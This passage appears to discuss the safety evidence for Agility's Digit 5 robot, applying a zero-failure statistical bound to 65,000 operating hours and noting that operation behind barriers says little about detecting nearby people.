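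Agility says that developers using AI for safety should measure how often it fails, including how well it detects its own failures, and keep monitoring it after deployment. Its robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. Even if none had a dangerous failure, the zero-failure rule would support only the claim that their dangerous failure rate is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the band for PL a. The robots also worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of how well Digit 5 will detect people who walk right up to it.
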